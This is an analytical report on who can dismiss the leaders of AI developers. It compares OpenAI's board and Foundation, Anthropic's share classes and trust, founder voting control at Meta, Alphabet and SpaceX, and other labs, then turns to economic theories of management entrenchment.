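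Directors who decide to keep Altman when they meet as the business's board will probably not decide to remove him when they meet as the Foundation's. Luciano-Adams reported that during *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, disputed OpenAI's claim that its nonprofit board controls the company. One advantage of the overlap is that the Foundation's directors see the business's board papers for themselves, whereas a nonprofit board with entirely separate members would know only what the business chose to tell it. Kolter and Christiano have no vote in the business, but at least Christiano, as an observer, can hear what its directors hear.

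### The two-thirds rule

The restructuring also changed the vote needed to dismiss Altman from a simple majority of the nonprofit's board to two-thirds of the business's nonemployee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The account comes from David Schizer, a law professor who was a paid expert witness for Musk. He had an interest in making the change look bad, but he was describing a written rule that OpenAI's lawyers could check.

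The rule binds the board of the business. As Schizer described it, the rule does not limit the Foundation, which can still replace the business's directors.

When OpenAI adopted the rule, the business had seven voting directors: Altman and six outsiders. The rule as reported leaves out Altman's vote because he is an employee, so dismissing him would take two-thirds of the six outsiders, or four votes. Altman would need three allies to block it. If his own vote counted, dismissal would take five of seven votes, and he would need only two allies.

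The supermajority rule protects Altman less than its name suggests. On the board of October 2025, his opponents needed four votes to remove him, the same number they would have needed under a simple majority of all seven directors if Altman had voted for himself. They also needed four votes in 2023, but the board then had only four directors besides Altman and his ally Greg Brockman, so a single doubter could have saved him. In October 2025, his opponents could have lost two of the six outsiders and still won.

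OpenAI's two-thirds rule matters more when some directors are absent. Under Delaware's default rule, four members of a seven-person board are a quorum, and three of those four can dismiss a chief executive. If OpenAI's rule requires the votes of two-thirds of all outside directors in office, an outside director's absence has the same effect as a vote to keep Altman.

It also makes more difference on some larger boards, and OpenAI enlarged its board in July 2026. The table gives the count for different numbers of outsiders, assuming Altman is the only employee on the board and everyone attends.

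| Outside directors | Votes needed under the two-thirds rule | Outsiders who can block | Votes needed under a simple majority, with Altman voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 of 7 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 of 8 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 5 of 9 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 of 10 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 6 of 11 |

A seventh and an eighth outside director would each raise the number of votes needed to dismiss Altman by one, while three opponents could still block a dismissal. Enlarging the board can therefore make him safer even if he has no influence over the new directors, because the organisers have to win over more people and each conversation is another chance for him to hear of the plan. Ilya Sutskever kept his 2023 memo secret because of that risk.

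### Going through the Foundation

Opponents who fall short of two-thirds could turn to the Foundation. Suppose the boards have their October 2025 members plus Christiano, and three of the six outsiders want Altman to go. They are one vote short on the business's board. The Foundation's board has nine directors, so the three would have a simple majority of five if Kolter and Christiano joined them. The five could then replace the three resisting outsiders on the business's board with people willing to dismiss Altman.

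The example assumes that the Foundation decides by simple majority, as boards usually do unless their own rules require more. It also assumes that Altman votes on the Foundation's board, where the reported exclusion of employees does not apply. If he did not vote, his opponents would have a majority of five to three.

So the two directors without votes in the business may matter more than their number suggests. But this route is slow and conspicuous. The Foundation would have to hold a meeting with Altman and his three supporters present, find three new directors, and hold a second vote in the business. In November 2023, Altman's supporters took only five days to reverse a dismissal that had already taken effect. With this route, they would have at least that long to act before a dismissal took effect.

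The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and today's board descends from the one that Altman and Microsoft negotiated in 2023. Altman or Microsoft had suggested three of the six outsiders, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, which is just enough to block a dismissal. The three are not necessarily Altman's allies, and D'Angelo had voted to dismiss him. But Altman still helped choose some of the directors who supervise him, which is common in companies but is something a board meant to guard a mission ought to prevent.

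### Anthropic's five kinds of share

At Anthropic, the two sources of control are easier to tell apart because different people hold them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. The founders hold most of the general vote, which covers everything shareholders decide in common, including the election of the other directors.

The founders needed special shares because they own little of the company. Amodei owns only about 2%, a person close to Anthropic told The Information, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked shareholders in September 2026 to approve the founders' voting control. Anthropic then described five classes of shares in its prospectus.

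| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders for their own holdings | General vote, 49.9% for the whole class | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven founders; a single share | General vote, 50.1% | No |
| T | The trust; a single share | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
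| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires | Yes |

The founders' 50.1% of the vote does not shrink when Anthropic issues more shares. They would also keep it if they sold or gave away nearly all their own stock, and each has pledged to give away 80%. For now they have more than 50.1%, because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. Together, those shares make up about a tenth of the company.

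Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that power over the general vote is separate from power over the election of the trust's directors. The founders' Class F share gives them no say in the ordinary election of those directors, so the claim in *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) that nobody would be able to outvote Amodei and the other six founders is true only of the general vote. Delaware law also protects the trust's directors from removal by other shareholders without cause.

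Amodei owns the founders' share with six others: his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not in the group, although Anthropic told Dina that it was still fair to call him a co-founder (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

With all seven in the group, four must agree on how to cast the vote. If no majority agrees, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares. Suppose three founders back a candidate for the board, three oppose her and one won't choose. If Class A holders vote 70% to 30% against her, so does the founders' share, and she loses. A deadlock among the founders would therefore let outside investors decide the general vote, which gives the founders a strong reason to settle disagreements in private.

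Four founders could also vote Amodei off the board, because the general vote fills his seat and two others. He would remain chief executive until the directors dismissed him. He can be sure of keeping his seat only if three of the other six founders, who include his sister, support him.

### Counting the votes to dismiss Amodei

The trust elects four of the seven directors on Anthropic's board, and the general vote elects the other three. If Delaware's ordinary majority rule applies and everyone attends, dismissing Amodei takes four votes.

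Before the listing, two of the other three seats belonged to Amodei and his sister, who chairs the board. Investors with preferred shares elected the third director, Yasmin Razavi, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Since the listing, the general vote has filled all three seats, so the founders decide who sits in them, and outside investors no longer have a director of their own.

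If the three directors whom the founders elect support Amodei, the trust's four directors can dismiss him only if they are unanimous, so he needs to win over just one of them. Altman, on the board of October 2025, needed to win over three of six outside directors. By a count of directors, then, Amodei is harder to dismiss than Altman, even though Anthropic has no reported two-thirds rule, because he starts with three votes and Altman's own vote does not count.

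Anthropic's trust is more independent of the company's board than OpenAI's Foundation is. The trust can remove the directors it elects, so it could replace one who refused to support removing a leader. No trustee sits on the board, and no founder sits on the trust. The trust has five places, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. If trustees decide on directors by majority, as they do when they appoint new trustees, three of the four could replace a director. The Foundation could do something similar to OpenAI's board, but most of the people voting would be the same directors who had already declined to act.

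Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO*, citing the final prospectus, that the trust can fill only three of its four seats on the seven-member board by its own decision, because the fourth needs an additional approval. If whoever holds that approval sided with the founders, they could refuse every candidate the trust proposed for that seat. The trust would then have to win over a director elected by the founders to get a majority.

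### An empty seat and a tied board

Something close to this happened in 2026, though nobody has suggested it was deliberate. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, when loops described the board. For more than four months, the trust and the shareholders had three directors each.

Anthropic says in its prospectus that the trust's directors will be a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, a count that includes empty seats. When one of the trust's seats is empty, the board has six directors, and dismissing Amodei takes four votes if all six attend. The trust's three directors cannot dismiss him by themselves, because a three-to-three vote fails.

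They could win if he were absent, since three is a majority of five, but a chief executive who expects a vote on his own job has a strong reason to attend.

The charter in force before the listing gave the chief executive a deciding vote when the board was tied, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest. He could not have used it in a vote on his own dismissal, where he plainly has a conflict, but a tie would have left him in office anyway. The power would matter for other decisions. Suppose management wanted the board to approve a large contract or a risky release, and the trust's three directors voted no while the other three voted yes. The tie would normally stop the plan, but Amodei could use his deciding vote to approve it. If the charter adopted at the listing kept this power, an empty trust seat takes the majority from the trust's directors and gives it to management.

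The trust can prevent this by filling its seats quickly, as loops urged it to do. Delay hurts only the trust, because founders can fill their own seats as soon as four of them agree on a name. Careful trustees may still want months to find the right person, and a vacancy may look harmless when everyone agrees.

### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's rules for removing leaders have changed since it created the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who worked on the design, describes an arrangement that a supermajority of stockholders could amend without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this a failsafe against the trustees, and the required supermajority was to grow as the company's technology became more powerful.

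*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, because it had not published the terms of the failsafe that let stockholders overrule the trust. But *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* read the company's charter as saying that the trust's special stock would exist until the trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not take away the holder's powers before then. It added that this reading "seems crazy", since it would make the trust permanent.

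Fortune reported in June 2026, before Anthropic's listing, that a supermajority of the company's investors could terminate the trust. In October, loops found nothing in the charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that the means of dismantling it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Both could be right, because the charter and the trust agreement are separate documents. A Wall Street Journal report, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described the trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed.

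The prospectus shifted attention from investors to the founders and employees, who can together overrule the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading. The employees' shares carry votes only on certain matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. Anthropic had planned for these votes to break ties on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026).

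Investors also cannot win a general vote against a united group of founders, because Class A holders have only 49.9% of the votes. If ending the trust required 75% of the general vote, the founders would need about half of the Class A votes, and outside investors could not reach 75% without the founders. Investors once had a failsafe against the trustees, but the founders can now veto its use.

How the employees would vote depends on the dispute. If the founders wanted to abolish the trust to release models faster, employees who had joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety might well refuse to vote for it. Class E excludes the founders, so they could not supply those votes themselves.

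A dispute over Amodei's job could go very differently. At OpenAI, nearly all the staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return, although they had no vote and had not seen the case against him. If Anthropic's trust dismissed Amodei and the staff reacted in the same way, they could vote as well as threaten to resign. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees could then overrule the trust. The employees' shares, which would protect the mission from the founders in the first dispute, would here protect the chief executive from the trust.

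The special share held by Anthropic's founders disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the group for 90 days. KSL reported that the board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust should outlast the founders' control, and Mowshowitz expects it to run the company from then on. If the trust's share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose. Anthropic said it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

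### The case that the rules protect the mission

Anthropic explains its reasons for creating the trust in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may legally weigh harm to outsiders when they decide whether to deploy a system. The company did not think this was enough for the problems it expected from very powerful AI. Directors can still choose not to weigh that harm, and shareholders can replace directors whose decisions they dislike. The trust removes most of this shareholder pressure by having people with no financial interest in the company choose most of the directors.

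The founders' share extends the protection to the remaining three seats and to shareholder proposals. Without it, investors holding a majority of the Class A votes could fill those three seats, and a single vacancy among the trust's directors would then let them tie the board. They could also use shareholder proposals to press for faster releases. Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its prospectus, according to KSL.

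Anthropic's largest backers are also its suppliers, but they cannot vote in its elections because their Class N shares carry no vote on general matters. A supplier therefore could not save Amodei's job by voting. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, by Zinner's figures. Seven companies, including Microsoft and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares at the time of the listing.

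Suppliers' contracts could still give them influence over Anthropic. Google had agreed to provide the company with further financing, subject to conditions, and $10 billion of that remained after the sale. AMD will buy up to another $2.5 billion of Anthropic's stock as the company takes delivery of AMD chips. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, almost all for computing, fall due within a year of September 2026. Zinner cautions that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to put pressure on the company.

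Anthropic is still in a better position than OpenAI was in 2023. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale, which would more than cover those commitments. Its directors could dismiss Amodei without fearing that the company would run out of cash that month. They would still have to worry about the roughly $900 billion of commitments spread over later years, which Anthropic can meet only if customers and lenders continue to trust it.

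The case for OpenAI's rule is simpler. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive with little preparation and reversed itself within five days, so the company has some reason to require broader agreement next time. Getting four of six outside directors to agree is feasible. A dismissal with that much support is also more likely to survive the reaction of staff and investors, because fewer directors will be left to lead the opposition.

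### The case that the rules protect the leaders

The same rules look worse if the danger comes from the leaders. Both companies adopted them under their present chief executives, and both sets of rules strengthened the leaders' position. Removing Altman used to take a simple majority and now takes two-thirds. Amodei and his co-founders went from a minority of the votes to a majority of the general vote, and investors lost their seat on the board.

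The argument that founders need protection from investors explains only part of the voting power they received, because the votes that keep out hostile directors also stop investors from removing a reckless or dishonest founder. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. If the trust failed to act against a reckless leader, these holders generally could not vote the leader out themselves.

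Two-thirds rules have the same weakness. OpenAI's rule applies equally whether directors want to dismiss Altman because a product is late or because he hid a safety problem. It also restricts the people least likely to be acting for investors. If the purpose were to stop commercial pressure from unseating a careful leader, OpenAI could have kept a simple majority for directors who serve on the safety committee, or for the Foundation.

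Fried objects to guardians, as well as chief executives, that nobody can easily remove, because a guardian can show poor judgement or be captured by the people it supervises. Fortune reported that his paper rates Anthropic's model above OpenAI's, partly because investors could end Anthropic's trust with a large enough majority. The listing has weakened that advantage. Ending the trust now appears to require the founders' support, which gives the trust a reason not to offend them.

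Amodei is almost fully insulated from outside investors, but a united trust could probably remove him if it filled all its seats and the founders and employees did not overrule it. Altman has no special votes against investors, but two boards could remove him, and most of the people who would have to do so sit on both. Neither leader is entrenched by votes alone, but both have rules that would give them time and warning, and the events of 2023 show how valuable those are.

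### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's structure depends heavily on the trust, so it matters who the trustees are. The four are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Bernanke joined in June 2026 and Stubbs in October, so half the trustees had served less than six months when Anthropic listed.

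None of them made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That may matter less for dismissing a chief executive than for judging a model, because a former central banker can recognise a misleading briefing, but spotting a skipped safety test takes a different kind of knowledge. The board also has a safety and risk committee, but in October 2026 its members were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

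The trustees choose their own successors, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. This keeps investors out of the choice. It also gives lasting influence to the first trustees, whom Anthropic's founders helped to select. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

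The founders have also kept a place in the process. The trust must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before appointing a new trustee. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to fill that committee with independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust controls the election of most of its directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee. The notice gives her no veto, but she will learn who is about to join the body that can replace the board, and she will have time to object.

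The charter used before the listing refers to a voting agreement to which the trust appears to be a party, and loops noted that this agreement could require the trust to appoint particular directors. The same charter entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, so the trustees did not rely entirely on management to volunteer information. However, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, and it has to rely on its directors for most information about what is happening inside the company.

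## Companies where founders hold most of the votes

Founders hold most of the votes at Meta, Google's parent company Alphabet, and SpaceX, which has owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI since February 2026. They are therefore the ones who could replace the directors. No trust or foundation oversees any of the three.

### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg co-founded Facebook in 2004 and is Meta's chief executive and chairman. His Class B shares carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares sold to the public carry one. He holds about 13% of the shares, and Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists his voting power as 60.8%.

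Meta's board could vote to dismiss Mark Zuckerberg. Eleven of its twelve directors are independent under Nasdaq's rules, although six of them help run companies that buy advertising from Meta. But all twelve stand for election every year, and Zuckerberg's votes decide the result. Directors who dismissed him could expect to lose their seats by the next annual meeting, and their replacements could rehire him. Eldon Klaassen tried to use the same power at Allegro.

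Zuckerberg could sell about a third of his shares and keep a majority of the votes. If the Class B shares fell below half the votes, Meta's board would automatically become staggered, with three-year terms, and only the board could fill empty seats. He would lose his majority, but the directors he had elected would become harder for anyone else to replace.

A consent order with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, places one limit on Zuckerberg's control by requiring Meta to have a committee of independent directors that oversees privacy. Another committee of independent directors has the sole authority to recommend who joins or leaves the privacy committee. The privacy committee also oversees Meta's compliance work on generative AI. Its members still need Zuckerberg's votes to stay on the board.

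### Alphabet

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold 27.4% and 25.3% of Alphabet's votes, a total of 52.7%, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). Their voting shares make up about 6% of all Alphabet's shares, not counting any non-voting Class C shares they own. Alphabet pays its employees in Class C shares, which it can issue in any number without reducing the founders' share of the votes.

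Unlike Zuckerberg, Page and Brin have handed the job of chief executive to a hired manager, Sundar Pichai, who took over in 2019 and holds less than 1% of the votes. Page, Brin and Pichai all sit on the ten-member board. The board can dismiss Pichai, and if it refused, Page and Brin could elect new directors who would.

Neither Page nor Brin could remove Pichai alone. If Page wanted to remove him and Brin wanted to keep him, Page would need another 22.6% of the votes to reach half. The other shareholders hold 47.3%, so he would need nearly half of their votes. Outside shareholders would then decide, as they would at Anthropic if its founders were deadlocked.

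Alphabet therefore has entrenched owners and a removable chief executive, which is an advantage for safety. If Pichai hid a dangerous test result, Page and Brin could dismiss him without admitting a mistake of their own, whereas Zuckerberg would have to admit his own mistake if he hid one at Meta. The advantage shrinks if the owners take part in the work, and Brin has gone back to working on Google's AI models, according to news reports. Page and Brin also gain from Alphabet's profits as other investors do, and if both wanted to take a risk with other people's safety, no shareholder could outvote them.

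### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind, the London laboratory that develops Google's Gemini models, tried for years to get the kind of independent oversight that Anthropic later built into its own structure. When Google bought the company in 2014, DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, had asked for an ethics board as part of the deal. Google agreed but never published the members' names.

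DeepMind's leaders then sought a separate legal structure because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that they had negotiated with Google for years, and that one of their ideas was a legal form used by nonprofits. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

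DeepMind had little bargaining power with Google. Its founders had sold the company, so they had no votes, and they depended on Google for money and computers. Alphabet wrote off about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt in 2019 alone. When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, Microsoft had offered to hire them. DeepMind's staff could have made the same threat, but nobody was in a position to make them a similar offer.

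In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both. He gained influence inside Google, but he answers to Pichai, whom Page and Brin can replace.

DeepMind's case suggests that a laboratory has to secure independent oversight before it needs a rich owner's money. Anthropic made its trust part of its governance structure while its founders still controlled the company, whereas DeepMind's leaders were asking a parent company to give up power it already had.

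### Shareholders who ask for equal votes

Outside shareholders regularly ask Meta and Alphabet to move to one vote per share. In 2026, a proposal from the pension plan of NorthStar, an investment firm, asked Meta's board to phase out the extra votes within seven years or on another timetable the board could justify. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records 1.31 billion votes for the proposal and 3.65 billion against, so 26.5% were in favor.

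Zuckerberg cast most of the votes against the proposal to give each Meta share an equal vote. *Meta AGM Results*, by the blogger corpgov, subtracts his 3.42 billion votes and finds that 85.2% of the rest were in favour. Anyone can check this calculation against Meta's official count, and it is correct if Zuckerberg voted all his shares against, as he almost certainly did. The proposers estimated outside support at 84% in 2024, as PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* records, and at 88% in 2025.

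The proposal cannot pass without Zuckerberg, because it would have won only about 39% of the vote even if every other shareholder had supported it. Even if it had passed, it would only have been a request to the board. Changing the shares' rights would take an amendment to the company's charter. Delaware law would give the Class B holders a separate vote on that amendment, and Zuckerberg holds 99.8% of Class B.

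NorthStar argued that Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta had led to repeated failures of oversight, and cited a day in October 2025 when alarm over AI spending cut the company's market value by $214 billion. The board replied that the share structure lets it and the managers focus on the long term. Both could be right. A founder with this much control can hold back a dangerous model even if the share price falls, but can also ignore investors who think he is being reckless.

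Outside shareholders do not seem to want Zuckerberg gone. By corpgov's method, about 79% of their votes supported his re-election as a director. They appear to want the power to remove him later, or at least the influence that comes with it. They lack that power even over ordinary directors: John Elkann, who had attended fewer than 75% of his required meetings, kept his seat although they withheld most of their votes from him.

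Alphabet's vote had a similar result. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the ballot, reports that the equal-vote proposal won 31.1%, and estimates that about 96% of the votes outside Class B supported it, assuming that every Class B share voted with the board.

However, giving every share an equal vote would probably not have made either company more cautious about AI. Shareholders at both companies voted on proposals about AI, and each proposal would have failed even without the founders' votes, as the table shows.

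| Proposal in 2026 | Support as counted | Estimated support without insiders' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: equal votes | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Meta: report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta: data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Alphabet: equal votes | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Alphabet: report on oversight of AI data use | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
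| Alphabet: add AI oversight to the audit committee's duties | 3.7% | 11.5% |

Most of these proposals asked for reports, and shareholders may have thought the reports useless even if they cared about the danger. None of the proposals concerned the release of a model. Still, the votes give little reason to think that outside investors would restrain a founder to protect the public, and investors who object to a founder's control are mostly protecting their own money.

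### SpaceX and xAI

Elon Musk's position at SpaceX is stronger than Zuckerberg's at Meta. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus dated 3 June, he will hold 82.4% of the votes after the company's stock market listing, or 84.4% if he exercises options he already has. Fortune (2026) put his ownership at 42%. About a fifth of all the votes come from 1.3 billion restricted shares, which Musk can already vote but will keep only if he meets certain conditions, including performance targets.

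Musk's Class B shares in SpaceX carry ten votes each, as Zuckerberg's do in Meta, but SpaceX's charter goes further than Meta's. It bars anyone from removing Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board without the approval of a majority of the Class B votes. Musk holds about 94% of Class B, so he cannot be removed without his own consent. Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg and force him to overrule them in public, but SpaceX's directors could not dismiss Musk even by a unanimous vote.

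The directors could try to block a decision, such as releasing a dangerous version of xAI's Grok model. But the Class B shares elect 51% of the board, rounded up, which is five seats on a board of eight. Musk can remove those directors at any time without giving a reason.

Musk could keep this power with a much smaller stake, because the charter ties his job to his share of Class B, not his share of the company. Other holders have about 384 million Class B shares. If they kept them, Musk would need only slightly more than that, or about 3% of the company, to stay in control of the class. A Class B share normally becomes a Class A share when sold, so his sales would not add to anyone else's Class B holdings. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected that Class B would go on electing 51% of the directors as long as a single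 Class B share remained (CII, 2026).

In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) argue that Musk may not always be the best person to run SpaceX, in reply to the many investors who think he is and would rather nobody interfered with him. Musk was 54 when they wrote. If he died or became incapacitated, control would presumably pass to his heirs or to the managers of his trusts, whom the prospectus doesn't name. They also point out that the company guarantees Musk his job, but he doesn't promise how much time he will spend on it.

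Shareholders who cannot vote a leader out can sometimes sue. In a *derivative suit*, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually because its directors harmed it and will not bring the suit. SpaceX's bylaws let shareholders bring such a suit only if they together hold at least 3% of the company, or about $53 billion of stock at the expected price of $135 a share. Besides Musk, the only holder with that much stock in the prospectus's ownership table is a group of investment funds linked to Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director.

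The bylaws restrict other shareholder lawsuits too:

- Shareholders must sue in the Texas Business Court, and if that court cannot take the case, they must generally go to arbitration in Houston.
- They give up the right to a jury.
- They cannot bring a class action, in which many people sue together, unless SpaceX agrees.

Texas law also presumes that directors and officers acted in good faith. A shareholder has to prove that they breached a duty and that the breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. SpaceX concedes in the prospectus that a court might refuse to enforce some of its restrictions.

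Even proposing equal votes per share would be harder at SpaceX than at Meta. At SpaceX, a shareholder who wants to put a proposal to the annual meeting must canvass the holders of at least 67% of the votes. All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18%, so the shareholder would have to canvass Musk.

These limits apply to disputes between shareholders and the company or its leaders. Someone harmed by Grok could still sue SpaceX in the ordinary way, so the company would still pay for some harm to outsiders. But derivative suits can make leaders answer for such harm too. Meta's shareholders brought one over the company's handling of users' data, and it ended in a $190 million settlement in 2025, according to NorthStar's proposal. A similar suit at SpaceX would need the backing of investors whose shares are worth $53 billion in total.

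### Thinking Machines Lab, Safe Superintelligence and DeepSeek

Private companies don't have to publish their voting rules, so most of what is known about them comes from news reports.

Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer when its board dismissed Altman, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. The Information and other outlets reported that year that her vote on its board outweighs those of all the other directors combined. If the reports are right, the board cannot dismiss her without her consent. Her voting control did not prevent two of her co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, from returning to OpenAI in January 2026.

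Ilya Sutskever, who wrote the memos against Altman, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company said at the start that it planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, and that this would protect safety from short-term commercial pressure. Sutskever became chief executive in 2025, after his co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta. The company has not published rules on who could remove him.

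*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes research by the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, which found that neither Murati's company nor Sutskever's adopted a mission guardian. Both founders had seen a nonprofit board fail to remove a chief executive and nearly lose the company. That is a good reason to doubt such boards, but the founders are also now the people a guardian could remove.

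Liang Wenfeng, the founder and majority owner of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, financed it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. News reports in early 2025, based on Chinese company records, said he controlled about 84% of it. Chinese company law lets holders of two-thirds of the votes change a company's charter, so with that share, nobody inside the company could have removed him or stopped him from rewriting its rules.

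### The developers compared

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers in the table with a mission guardian. Their chief executives and Pichai are the only ones in the table who do not seem to control the votes needed to dismiss them, although little is known about Sutskever's position. The figures for Thinking Machines Lab and DeepSeek date from 2025.

| Developer | Who holds the votes | Their ownership | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Mission guardian |
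|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg, 60.8% | About 13% | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace its members | None |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, 52.7% together | About 6%, plus any non-voting shares | The board, which Page and Brin can replace if they agree | None |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk, 82.4% | About 42% | Musk, through his Class B shares | None |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all the directors | 26% | Two-thirds of the business's outside directors, whom the Foundation can replace | OpenAI Foundation |
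| Anthropic | Seven founders, just over half of the general vote; the trust elects four of seven directors | Founders, about a tenth; the trust, none | A majority of the board | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Murati, reportedly a majority on the board | Not public | Reportedly nobody without Murati's consent | None |
| Safe Superintelligence | Not public | Not public | Not public | None |
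| DeepSeek | Liang, about 84% | Majority, through his own companies | Liang | None known |

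## Theories of why managers entrench themselves and how that changes risk

Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk are hard to remove because of their shareholder votes. Most of the economic theory of entrenchment is about hired managers who own little of the company and could lawfully lose their jobs at the next board meeting. Sam Altman was in roughly this position in 2023, when he said he held no shares in OpenAI. Economists built this theory to explain losses to shareholders, so it must be extended to cover harm to the public.

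### Making oneself costly to replace

Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, argued that managers protect their jobs by investing the company's money in assets that are worth more under them than under anyone else. In one of their examples, a railroad has plenty of spare cash, and its chief executive is the best person available to run a railroad. He spends the cash on upgrading it, even if shareholders would gain more from a dividend. The upgrade makes the company depend more on someone who is good at running railroads.

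In a hypothetical example, a company with ordinary investments is worth 100 under the incumbent manager and 105 under a rival, so the board replaces the incumbent. If he instead chooses investments tailored to his own skills and contacts, the company is worth 97 under him and 90 under the rival, so the board keeps him. The owners end up with 97 instead of 105, losing 3 from the worse investments and 5 from missing the better manager.

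This can happen even if every director is loyal. The board may let the tailored investments through because it doesn't know enough to judge them, or because it likes the strategy. By the time it considers replacing the manager, the money has been spent, and keeping him is the better choice, at 97 against 90. The investment protects him only if it is hard to undo. A specialised plant that would sell only at a large loss meets that condition, but newly hired workers don't, because a successor can dismiss them.

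The same reasoning leads a manager to overspend on projects he is good at. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a project brings in 20 times the square root of the money spent on it under the incumbent, and 16 times under the best replacement. The company does best if he spends 100, which brings in 200 and leaves 100 after costs. If he spends 196, the project brings in 280 and leaves only 84. But the gap between his revenue and the replacement's grows from 40 to 56. If he can bargain for half of that gap as pay, his pay rises from 20 to 28.

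The manager overspends less when he owns more of the company. With a fifth of the shares, he spends 196 rather than 100, because his pay plus his share of what remains comes to 39.2 instead of 36. With half the shares he would spend 121, and the company would lose only 1. In Shleifer and Vishny's basic model, only the manager's own stake limits his overspending, though they expect that in practice the board or a hostile bidder would step in if profits fell too far.

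Shleifer and Vishny's argument about promises is the most relevant to AI companies. A company keeps the benefit of a manager's promise after he leaves if the promise is written into a contract, but loses it if the promise rested on his personal reputation. Valuable employees may trust a particular chief executive to promote them or to stay committed to their kind of work, and some quit when he leaves because they expect less from his successor. Shleifer and Vishny mention that the film director Steven Spielberg threatened to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, its chief executive, left.

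This also explains the finding that share prices sometimes jump when an executive dies suddenly, even at companies that would have lost money by firing him. When he dies, the company stops paying his salary and probably inherits many of the relationships he would have taken with him if the board had fired him.

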